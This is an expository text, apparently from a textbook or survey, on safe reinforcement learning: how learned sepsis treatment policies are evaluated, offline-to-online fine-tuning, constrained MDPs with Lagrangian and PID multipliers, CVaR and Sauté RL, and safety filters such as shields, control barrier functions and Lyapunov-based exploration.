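If doctors never gave the drug, 32.5 percent of all patients would die, compared with 22 percent if everyone received it. Yet among patients whose doctors happened to follow this policy of never giving the drug, only 10.5 percent die, compared with 36.4 percent of the others. The policy looks excellent in this comparison because doctors mostly withheld the drug from people who were not very ill.

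Earlier work on sepsis used the same kind of evidence. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020), Raghu and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between recommended and actual doses and found that mortality was lowest when the two matched.

Omer Gottesman and colleagues objected to such evaluations in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) and *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019). They warned about confounding, and also that a large database may contain very few patients whose treatment resembles the new policy. Three days of care include 18 decisions, one every four hours. If doctors agree with the policy 70 percent of the time at each decision, only about 28 of 17,083 patients would have received the recommended treatment throughout. At 50 percent agreement,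 there would probably be none. Gottesman and colleagues also asked researchers to check whether the recommendations make medical sense. Jeter and colleagues (2019) did this for the AI Clinician by examining its suggestions for individual patients, which an average value can hide.

Raghu and colleagues (2017) had acknowledged part of the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Their policy recommends one dose for each patient state, so the importance weight drops to zero as soon as a doctor chooses another. Their doubly robust estimate therefore relied mostly on the learned model's prediction, and they could not easily give statistical guarantees.

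Later studies have refined the methods, but whether such a policy would help patients remains unclear. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (2024) found that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85 percent of the time and gave no treatment about 25 percent of the time. Every learned policy in the comparison withheld treatment less often than the doctors did. This difference might be an improvement or a result of gaps in the data. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still call evaluation a severe challenge and propose a new reward and a new estimator.

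*Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (2023) extends the approach to another drug. Its policy was associated with lower mortality than the doctors' own, but the researchers asked for tests on outside data before any clinical trial. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, notes that doctors also act on impressions they never record. It recommends treating most of these results as hypotheses and testing them prospectively on new patients before they guide treatment.

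The AI Clinician may have found better doses, but the retrospective evidence cannot show whether the treatment was better or the patients were healthier.

### Why performance can drop when learning resumes

Some owners can allow a limited number of real steps after offline training. In offline-to-online reinforcement learning, the agent uses these steps to collect new data and continue learning. The new data can correct errors that remain after training on a fixed log, but the policy often gets worse before it improves.

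One reason a pretrained policy can get worse during fine-tuning is that its critic's values are on the wrong scale. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 10, but a pessimistic critic estimates it at 2. The policy still chooses that action because the critic's estimates for all the others are even lower. During fine-tuning, the agent tries another action that is worth 5. Once the critic learns this from the new data, the policy switches to the worse action because 5 exceeds 2. The policy recovers only after the critic also corrects its estimate for the first action.

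The critic can also make the opposite error and overrate an action that is missing from the log. Once nothing keeps the policy close to the log, the agent will try that action. The bad result corrects the estimate, as in ordinary online learning, but the agent may have to try many such actions. A critic that trains only on the data collected online can also lose what it learned from the log.

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the scale of the value estimates. It modifies CQL so that training stops lowering an action's estimated value once the estimate falls below the behavior policy's value in that state, which can be estimated from the logged returns. If the behavior policy earns 6 on average in the example, the estimate for the good action stays near 6 or above, and discovering an action worth 5 does no harm. Nakamoto and colleagues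 reported that Cal-QL beat earlier methods on 9 of 11 fine-tuning tasks.

RLPD, from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023), skips offline training and trains an ordinary off-policy agent online from scratch. Half of each training batch comes from the logged data and half from the agent's own new steps. Layer normalization keeps the critic from giving extreme values to unfamiliar actions, and an ensemble of critics allows many updates per step. Ball and colleagues reported improvements of up to 2.5 times over earlier approaches. RLPD has no pretrained policy that online training could make worse, but its first episodes come from an untrained policy, so it can't be used where early failures are unacceptable.

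Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed a warm start in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. The pretrained policy first acts for a short period without updates, so this warm-up is only as safe as that policy. The data it collects fills the new replay buffer, and the critic begins fine-tuning with examples of the policy's own actions and rewards. The agent can then discard the old log and learn with an ordinary online method. In their experiments, this approach learned faster and reached higher scores than methods that kept the log.

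### Which policy to fine-tune

Fine-tuning remains unpredictable even with these remedies. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) trained 16 policies for each of 23 logs, using four combinations of settings for each of four algorithms (Cal-QL, ReBRAC, IQL and the older AWAC). During fine-tuning, some policies improved steadily, while others stalled or lost their earlier gains. Even with the same algorithm and settings, a different starting state could change the outcome.

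They then compared ways of spending a million real steps. On their scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy that any of the 16 could have become:

| Use of the real steps | Average score |
|---|---|
| Deploy a random pretrained policy without fine-tuning | 16.3 |
| Deploy the pretrained policy with the highest estimated value | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune one random policy | 64.3 |
| Divide the steps equally among all 16 | 63.1 |
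| Choose repeatedly which policy to fine-tune | 82.3 |

The last method, the paper's own, fits a straight line to each policy's recent scores and extends it a few rounds ahead. It then fine-tunes the policy that seems most likely to beat the best score so far. This works badly when good policies show no early sign of improvement, as happened with Swimmer and Ant. A fifth of the steps in every round go to measuring the policy instead of training it.

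The pretrained policies in this experiment were unusually poor. On Hopper, even the best scored about 1, although offline methods can reach near-expert performance on similar logs. Bozkurt and colleagues used mostly default settings, so fine-tuning would probably improve a well-tuned policy by less than the gap between 28.6 and 82.3.

### Whether to keep options open

If a policy will continue to learn, the one with the best immediate score may not be the best starting point. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Ni, Jain and colleagues argued that offline training should then produce an "adaptive policy prior", a starting policy that can still improve.

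Ni and colleagues object to conservatism because it nearly eliminates some actions. An action with a probability of one in 100,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 decisions. At one in 100, the agent would try it about 100 times and could find out whether it is any good. Online learning alone may not restore the rare action. Ni and colleagues cite evidence from language models that reinforcement learning often changes how often existing behaviors occur instead of discovering new ones.

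An adaptive policy must remember recent results, sometimes try actions whose outcomes are uncertain, and switch to others when those fail. Ni and colleagues suggest training it as NEUBAY does, across many models that all fit the logged data. The policy then explores only when the expected gain from what it might learn exceeds the expected loss from trying.

They propose rewarding this ability by judging a policy on its total return over several episodes. Suppose a conservative policy earns 60 in every episode, while an adaptive one earns 40 in each of the first three, as it explores, and 80 in each episode after that. Their total returns are equal after six episodes, and the adaptive policy is ahead from the seventh. A one-episode test would favor the conservative policy.

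The case against this is strongest when the policy must already be sound at its first deployment. In sepsis treatment, each episode is a different patient, so the first three patients would receive worse treatment for the benefit of later ones. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that conservatism suits high-stakes deployment, that adaptive policies may still need some of it, and that less pessimistic training can bring back overestimated values. Their position paper has no new experiments, and they note that few benchmarks measure whether an offline policy can improve later.

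Others would leave adaptation to the online stage, as RLPD does. Ni and colleagues consider this reasonable when the agent can interact a lot with the environment, but not when it has only a few episodes to recover actions that offline training removed.

An owner who needs a sound first policy can start with a conservative one and keep the log and learned models. The owner can later use them to train a more exploratory policy, once there are real results to compare it with and some way to prevent harm while it learns.

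## Limiting expected cost

One way to write a safety budget into a learning problem is to give every step a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with such a cost function and a limit d. The agent has to

maximize J(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected return of the policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. Researchers either discount the cost like the return or add it up over an episode without discounting. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

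Suppose that every failure of the machine from the first section spills some oil, and a regulator allows an average of 0.35 failures a week. Three policies that all maintain a running machine have these long-run averages:

| At a breakdown | Failures per week | Profit per week |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 0.400 | $32.00 |
| Replace 36 percent of the time, otherwise repair | 0.350 | $24.25 |
| Always replace | 0.286 | $14.29 |

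The policy in the middle row is the best one that meets the limit. It has to choose at random between repairing and replacing, because always repairing breaks the limit and always replacing gives up $10 a week to be safer than the regulator requires.

### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

Subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward for every failure would allow the use of an ordinary method, but no value of λ singles out the policy that the owner wants. Always repairing scores best when λ is below $155, always replacing scores best when it is above $155, and all three policies tie at exactly $155. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) warns that, in general, a fixed penalty need not recover the best policy under a constraint.

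Calculating the $155 also required the failure probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. The right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the needed penalty ten times larger. The balance between reward and cost can also shift during training, so a penalty that works early on may be too small later.

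### A multiplier that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method learns the penalty along with the policy. It uses the function

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. The policy tries to make L large, while λ moves to make it small. If a policy exceeds the limit, a growing λ can push L down without end, so that policy cannot win. If a policy stays under the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where only the return counts. The best policy in this contest is therefore the best one that meets the limit.

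In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and moving λ a small step in the direction that lowers L:

λ ← max(0, λ + K · (J_C(π) − d))

The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. This method works with almost any learning algorithm, including those used to train language models, which explains much of its popularity.

The multiplier takes time to respond, however. Suppose the limit is 25, a robot's policy has a cost of 35 per episode, λ starts at 0 and K is 0.05. Suppose also that each policy update raises the cost by 10 in pursuit of reward and lowers it by 10λ because of the penalty, so the two effects balance at λ = 1. Five updates give:

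| Update | Measured cost | New λ | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 0.50 | +5.0 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 1.25 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 1.88 | −8.8 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 2.06 | −10.6 |
| 5 | 18.1 | 1.72 | −7.2 |

The cost starts over the limit and rises further because the multiplier λ is still too small. By the fifth update, the cost is well under the limit, but λ has grown larger than necessary, so the cost keeps falling, to 10.9. The multiplier then drops to zero, and the cost is over the limit again at the ninth measurement.

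Control engineers call a rule that adds up past errors an integral controller, and this kind of oscillation is typical of a badly tuned one. Stooke and colleagues saw the oscillation when they trained Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot, to press buttons while avoiding hazards.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the slow multiplier by imposing the limit on every policy update. It extends TRPO, an on-policy method that keeps each new policy close to the last one. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, write the update from the current policy π_k as the following problem:

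maximize the average of A(s, a), subject to
J_C(π_k) + (average of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ≤ d
D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

A is how much more return an action brings than the current policy's usual choice, and A_C is how much more cost it brings. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the current one. Suppose the current cost is 30, the limit is 25 and γ is 0.99. A_C must then average −0.05 or less per step over the new policy's actions, because 1/(1 − γ) = 100 and 30 − 0.05 × 100 = 25.

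This prediction is approximate. The averages use states that the old policy visited, so they miss the costs in a corridor that only the new policy enters. CPO also uses linear approximations of the return and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, all estimated from a limited sample. Its theory therefore limits how far the cost can exceed d after an update, but the cost can still exceed d.

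Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) first takes the step that most improves the return, then moves the policy back towards the set of policies that meet the limit. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) adds log(d − J_C)/t to the objective, where J_C is the expected cost, d is its limit and t is a hyperparameter. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit and is undefined above it, which is a problem if the untrained policy starts there.

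CPO is more complex than plain Lagrangian methods but not clearly better. Its updates need a slow search for an acceptable step size, and Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which the Lagrangian methods performed as well or better.

### Faster multipliers

Stooke and colleagues kept the Lagrangian method and changed how the multiplier responds. Their rule is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

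λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

Δ is the current excess over the limit. I is the running total of past excesses and never goes below zero. ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the plain Lagrangian update.

In the worked example, adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.05 raises λ to 1 instead of 0.5 at the first update. The measured costs become 35, 35, 30, 25 and 22.5, and from the eighth measurement on they stay within 1 of the limit. The derivative term can act even earlier because it raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

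In the experiments, a larger K_I alone also removed the oscillation, but at K_I = 0.1 the multiplier jumped between extremes and the return fell. Adding a proportional term kept the cost steady at a smaller K_I without lowering the return. In four tasks with different robots, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training over a wide range of K_I values. Stooke and colleagues also rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning then looked nearly the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

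Later results for PID are mixed. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) found no significant difference between PID and the plain multiplier, even after extensive tuning of PID. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) reports that PID often fails to beat the plain update in practice.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering controller that adds two parts to PID. An observer estimates from recent costs how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or a changing policy, and the controller adjusts λ to compensate. A reference path lowers the target gradually from the initial cost to the limit, which avoids a sudden jump in the penalty.

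For example, suppose the initial cost is 65 and neither rising nor falling, the limit is 25, and the tightening speed is 0.1 per update. The target is still 54.4 after 10 updates and 26.6 after 50. The method therefore allows some excess cost early in training to avoid larger swings later.

The paper reports up to 74 percent fewer violations, 89 percent smaller ones and 67 percent lower average cost. All three figures match a single comparison with PID, on one driving task, using PPO and the best of three values for one control gain. With the worst of the three values, the violation rate was only 12 percent lower than PID's. The main results cover more algorithms and are more modest. This selection shows the percentage of violations during training:

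| Algorithm and task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TD3, CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |

ADRC had the lowest rate in all eight combinations in the full table, between 4 and 50 percent lower than the plain multiplier's. The improvement is therefore probably real, but some results varied widely between runs. For PPO on RacecarGoal, the standard deviations were above 20 percentage points for both PID and ADRC.

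### Exceeding the limit during training

Even the best entry in that table has violations 29 percent of the time. These are tolerable in a simulated car, but on a real machine each one uses up part of the safety budget. The convergence proofs that Stooke and colleagues discuss do little to solve this problem, because they rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many bad policies before the penalty takes full effect.

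The final policy may not meet the limit either. In the machine example, a multiplier that moves slightly above and below $155 makes the policy alternate between always repairing and always replacing. The average over training can be exactly 0.35 failures a week, but the owner deploys only one policy, and depending on when training stops, it could be the one with 0.40.

Tran and colleagues damp the oscillation by adding a bonus for random choice to the policy's objective and a term that discourages large multipliers. They prove that the last policy then approaches the best constrained one. For problems small enough for a table, their bound on the number of episodes grows with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε¹⁴ in an earlier analysis. Halving the error still multiplies the bound by 64, so the result is more useful as a guarantee of convergence than as a guide to how long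 to train.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues evaluated final policies on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. ADRC cut the violation rate from 28 to 14 percent with PPO and from 38 to 12 percent with TRPO. It also lowered the average cost, but a violation rate of roughly one in eight is still high for a finished policy.

### Averages that hide bad episodes

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still be dangerous. If 95 percent of episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 5 percent have a cost of 500, the average is 25, so the policy satisfies the constraint of a CMDP with a limit of 25.

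Sootla and colleagues measured the spread of costs on several simulated tasks. In Car Goal, a car has to reach a goal next to an unsafe region. In Reacher, a robot arm has to keep away from one. The table gives the average cost per episode and the costs that 90 and 99 percent of episodes did not exceed, all during training:

| Method | Car Goal: average | 90% | 99% | Reacher: average | 90% | 99% |
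|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| TRPO with plain multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| TRPO with PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| CVaR multiplier | 1.0 | 0 | 39 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

On Car Goal, the first three constrained methods have average costs between 14 and 17, but one episode in ten has a cost of about 50. The methods still satisfy the CMDP's constraint, which limits only the average cost. Sootla and colleagues set that limit to the average cost of TRPO without any constraint, which is about 20. Because TRPO already met the limit on average, almost nothing pushed the multipliers up.

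Reacher is the harder test because its limit of 10 is about half of what unconstrained TRPO incurs. Every constrained method meets the limit on average, but with the plain multiplier and CPO, more than a tenth of episodes exceed it. The multiplier methods had not stabilized on this task, so longer or better training might have changed their figures.

Bad episodes can occur even without chance events. Sootla and colleagues built a double-pendulum balancing task in which only the starting position varied. The Lagrangian method and CPO learned to keep the cost low from some starting positions and to pursue the task at high cost from others. The average cost met the limit, but the episodes that exceeded it could be predicted from their starting positions.

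### Limiting the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average of the worst episodes instead of the average of all of them. For a random cost X and a level α between 0 and 1,

CVaR_α(X) = min over ν of [ ν + E max(X − ν, 0) / (1 − α) ]

CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst 1 − α share of episodes. If 5 percent of episodes cost 500 and the rest cost 0, CVaR is 500 for the worst 5 percent and 250 for the worst 10 percent, since half of those episodes cost nothing. A limit of 25 on either figure would reject the policy. The only change to the multiplier method is that it compares CVaR, rather than the average cost, with the limit.

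The drawback is that bad episodes are rare, so there is little data on them. In a batch of 100 episodes, the worst 1 percent is a single episode, and whether the multiplier rises or falls depends on that episode alone. Sootla and colleagues applied the limit to roughly the worst 1 percent of episodes. This worked much better than limiting the average cost on the Car Goal task, but it failed on Reacher.

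Sauté RL, their own method, applies the limit to every episode. It adds the remaining safety budget z to the state. The budget starts at d, and each step subtracts that step's cost:

z ← z − cost

If the costs are discounted, the result is also divided by the discount factor. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least 0. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty at every step instead. Because the agent observes z, it can drive a car more carefully with 5 of its 20 units left than with 18 left, whereas an ordinary policy acts the same in both cases.

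The change is in the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it without a multiplier. An agent trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could also work with different budgets without further training.

With an infinite penalty, a policy that solves the new problem at finite cost stays within the budget with probability one, but real training needs a finite penalty. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 or more produced new outliers, perhaps for numerical reasons.

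The Car Goal figures also suggest that the guarantee was not exact. If 99 percent of episodes have zero cost and the average is 0.22, the remaining 1 percent must average about 22, slightly more than the limit. That is still far better than the other methods, with only a small drop in the task score, from 2.96 to 2.81. However, Sauté RL does not prevent violations while it learns, and the original experiments did not test it with several limits at once.

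A limit on each episode's total still does not set a limit for individual steps. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore give every state its own limit and use a neural network to produce a multiplier for each state. Safety filters deal with single steps more directly, by checking each action before the robot carries it out.

### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Theoretical papers often report the total violation over all of training, and the definition of that total matters. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, define it over K episodes as

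max(0, Σ (J_C(π_k) − d))

where π_k is the policy in episode k. The sum comes before the maximum, so episodes below the limit can make up for episodes above it. Suppose the limit is 25, the expected cost is 45 in each of the first 50 episodes and 5 in each of the next 50. The excess of 1,000 and the shortfall of 1,000 cancel, and the total violation is zero.

A stricter definition, hard violation, takes the maximum for each episode before adding them up, which gives 1,000 in this case. Stooke and colleagues used a total of this kind in their experiments. Letting low-cost episodes cancel high-cost ones is reasonable if the cost is money or energy, because a saving tomorrow makes up for spending today, but it makes no sense for collisions.

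### The price of allowing no violation

Liu and colleagues use their total only as a step towards a different result: how many episodes it takes to find a single good policy. They consider a table with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1. The policy's return must be within ε of the best one that meets the limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is

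- S · A · H³ / ε² if the expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε
- S · A · H⁵ / (ε² · ζ²) if the expected cost may not exceed the limit at all

The Slater constant ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, the first formula gives 320,000 episodes, and the second gives 32 million if ζ = 2.

The first formula matches the known minimum for problems without a cost limit, so a limit that allows a small excess adds almost nothing to the difficulty. The extra factor H²/ζ² in the second formula comes from a safety margin. The learner's cost estimates contain errors, so it has to aim for a limit slightly below d. Lowering the limit by Δ reduces the best return by roughly λΔ, where λ is the ideal multiplier and can be as large as H/ζ. Keeping this loss within ε therefore requires a margin of at most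 ε · ζ/H, and the learner must estimate costs to that accuracy. Substituting ε · ζ/H for ε in the first formula gives the second.

For the machine, λ is 155 at the regulator's limit, so aiming for 0.34 failures a week instead of 0.35 would cost the owner $1.55 a week. That margin is affordable, but it becomes very expensive when even the safest policy barely meets the limit, because ζ is then close to zero. If the limit is zero, ζ is zero too, and the second formula gives no finite number.

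The "no violation" guarantee covers only the expected cost of the final policy. Episodes during training can exceed the limit, and so can individual episodes run with the final policy. The proof covers only tabular problems with a single limit, which excludes most robots.

### What the benchmarks compare

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) set the pattern for experiments in this area. Simulated robots, from a simple point to the 12-jointed Doggo, move to a series of goals over 1,000 steps and incur a cost when they touch a hazard. Safety Gym came with only three safe learning methods. The 2019 comparison that favored Lagrangian methods over CPO used Safety Gym, so its result covers only a few tasks and one set of implementations.

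Safety-Gymnasium (2023) offers a wider range of tasks. Zhao and colleagues built GUARD because they considered Safety-Gymnasium too limited in its support for newer algorithms and its choice of robots, constraints and locomotion goals. GUARD adds drones, robot arms and walking robots, as well as tasks such as chasing and defending. It includes eight learning methods, seven with some safety component, all built on TRPO with the same network size. This helps separate the effect of the safety component from that of the underlying algorithm, but it leaves out off-policy and model-based methods.

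Results under the same benchmark name are not always comparable. Safety Gym normally places hazards at random, but Sootla and colleagues used a version with a fixed unsafe region because random placement can create episodes that no policy can complete safely. Such episodes would be an unfair test of a method designed to keep every episode within its limit, but they matter little for one that limits the average across episodes.

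### Harm that the cost function omits

These benchmarks use the same cost function to train a policy and to judge it. If the function leaves out the harm that matters, the policy can cause that harm and still get a perfect safety score.

In Sootla and colleagues' version of Safety Gym, the robot incurs a cost for every time step it spends in the unsafe region. Suppose the region is 2 meters wide and there are 10 steps a second. Crossing at half a meter a second takes 40 steps and crossing at 2 meters a second takes 10, so only the fast crossing meets a limit of 20. If the region represents a factory floor with people on it, the fast crossing is more dangerous, but a method that enforces the limit perfectly will teach the robot to speed up.

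None of the methods above can detect this, because a better multiplier, a limit on the worst episodes and a larger safety margin all take the cost function as given. The check has to come from outside the learning process. People who know the task can watch episodes with a low cost and a high return, since a policy that exploits a gap in the cost function will produce such episodes. Engineers can also check whether the cost function assigns a high cost to recorded accidents and near misses. If the harms differ in kind, such as collisions and spills, separate costs with separate limits prevent the policy from trading one for the other.

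## Preventing unsafe actions during learning

A Lagrange multiplier increases the penalty for harm only after the agent has caused some. To prevent harm, a program must check whether each action is safe before the agent takes it. That check requires knowledge the agent has not yet gained from its own trials.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes safe exploration without prior knowledge as ill-posed, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the environment. Suppose a boiler has two unlabeled valves, one that releases the pressure and one that bursts the tank, and a second boiler has them the other way round. An agent with no prior knowledge can't tell the boilers apart, so whichever valve it opens will burst the tank on one of them, and waiting doesn't help if the pressure is rising.

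Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove how well a learner can respect cost limits given different initial knowledge, when states and actions are few enough to list in a table. If the learner starts with a policy that stays strictly below every limit, then with high probability every policy it runs can respect the limits, even if it has to estimate the starting policy's costs. If it has to find a safe policy first, it may exceed the limits, but the total excess stays below a constant however long learning continues.

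### With a trusted model

A shield is a safety filter for problems with a finite number of states. Before training, a program marks the forbidden states. It then marks every state where all available actions might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. During training, the shield blocks any action that might lead to a marked state and substitutes one that can't. The program needs a list of the possible next states for each action, but not their probabilities. The number of states limits this approach, since ten sensors with ten possible readings each give ten billion states.

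A control barrier function does a similar job for continuous quantities such as distance and speed. It is a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or positive wherever the system can still stay safe, and negative elsewhere. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −κ · h(x)

where κ is a positive constant. Far from danger, h may fall quickly, but at h = 0 it may not fall at all. A system that starts with h at or above zero therefore stays there.

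Take a vehicle that is d meters from a wall and moving at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by b = 5 meters a second each second. It needs v²/(2b) meters to stop, so h = d − v²/(2b) is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If the vehicle accelerates at a rate a, then h changes at a rate of −v · (1 + a/b), and the barrier condition becomes

a ≤ b · (κ · h/v − 1)

At 10 meters a second, the stopping distance is 10 meters, and the filter sets these limits on acceleration, where negative numbers mean braking:

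| Distance to wall | h | Limit with κ = 1 | Limit with κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 14 m | 4 | −3 | 5 |
| 12 m | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is at least zero, so the filter always has a permitted action. The vehicle stops before the wall regardless of what the learning agent proposes.

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the vehicle by only 4 meters per second each second, so it needs 12.5 meters to stop. If the agent keeps to 10 meters per second for as long as the filter allows, the filter with κ = 5 starts braking 12 meters from the wall. The model gives h = 2 there, but the true value is −0.5, and the vehicle hits the wall at nearly 4 meters per second. With κ = 1, the filter starts braking at 20 meters and never requires more braking than the wet brakes can deliver, so the vehicle stops in time.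 The lower κ happens to compensate for the model's error here, but the proof does not guarantee that it will. Using b = 4 in the barrier would restore the guarantee, but the vehicle would brake earlier on dry roads.

The filter also requires the true state. At this speed, a delay of 0.2 seconds in the distance reading causes an error of 2 meters, which an engineer can subtract from h. Subtracting a margin does not help if the sensors cannot detect the obstacle.

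A second constraint can leave no permitted action. If a truck is following closely, the vehicle may have to keep its braking below 2 m/s², but need to brake at 4 m/s² to avoid the wall. The filter then has to break one of the limits, so the designers should decide beforehand which one.

A good h is hard to find for a more complicated machine. A predictive safety filter avoids the formula by searching at each step for a plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a known safe state, such as a standstill. If it finds none, it follows the last plan that worked. The search takes considerable computation, and the plans are only as reliable as the model.

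### With a known safe policy or region

An agent without an accurate model can start in a region where it has a safe policy and expand that region as it learns. A Lyapunov function V(x) can describe such a region. It measures how far the system is from its target and falls at every step under the safe policy, so the policy never leaves the set of states where V is below a fixed value. The falling V also brings the system back towards the target after an experiment, whereas a barrier function only keeps it inside a region.

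Suppose the tilt of a balancing robot grows by 20 percent at each step, and its motors can correct at most 1 degree per step. From a tilt of x degrees, full correction leaves a tilt of 1.2x − 1, which is less than x when x is below 5. With V = x², the safe region is therefore any tilt under 5 degrees. If the predicted next tilt may be wrong by up to w degrees, the worst result is 1.2x − 1 + w, and the safe region shrinks to tilts under 5(1 − w) degrees. That limit is 4 degrees when w is 0.2 and 1 degree when w is 0.8.

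The agent may try any action whose worst predicted result is inside the region. The data from these trials reduce w, so the region grows. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that combines Lyapunov functions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untested point a prediction and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is larger where there are few measurements nearby.

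An agent can also use a Gaussian process to expand a set of safe settings directly. Suppose a motor's vibration must stay below 10, and it is 4 at the known safe speed of 1,000 turns a minute. The model predicts 5 ± 3 at 1,200 turns and 6 ± 6 at 1,400. The agent may test 1,200, where the upper end of the predicted range is 8, but not 1,400, where it is 12. After the agent measures 5 at 1,200, the prediction for 1,400 narrows to 6 ± 3, so it may test 1,400 too.

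This can leave the agent stuck in a small region. If the motor shakes violently at 1,600 turns but runs smoothly and most efficiently at 2,000, the agent stops short of 1,600 and never finds the best speed. The optimality guarantee of Vignola and colleagues is limited in the same way, because it compares the final policy only with policies connected to a safe starting policy by a continuous path of safe policies. Reducing the safety margin can sometimes join two separate safe regions. Otherwise, the agent needs outside evidence, such as a record of another motor running at 2,000 turns. An agent can also be stuck from the start. In the balancing example, a prediction error of 1 degree leaves no safe region.

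If the assumptions are wrong, the agent can leave the safe region without warning. The Gaussian process assumes a certain smoothness, so if vibration rises more sharply than the engineer allowed for, the agent will test a dangerous speed classified as safe. A gust stronger than the assumed w can push the robot past the edge of its region, where it may still recover but the proof no longer applies.

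Thananjeyan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, builds the safe region from states from which the robot has already completed the task. The robot may explore outside it as long as it can probably return, and further successes enlarge the region. The theoretical guarantees still assume known dynamics, which may be random and nonlinear.

### With examples of failure

Where nobody can write down a model or a safe region, an agent can learn from recorded failures which actions tend to lead to trouble. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a safety critic on such examples before the robot starts its task. For a state and action, it estimates

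Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · (average of Q_risk(s′, a′))

where c is 1 if the state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. This is the probability of a future violation, discounted by how far away it is. With γ_risk = 0.8, a certain collision five steps ahead counts as 0.33 and one six steps ahead as 0.26.

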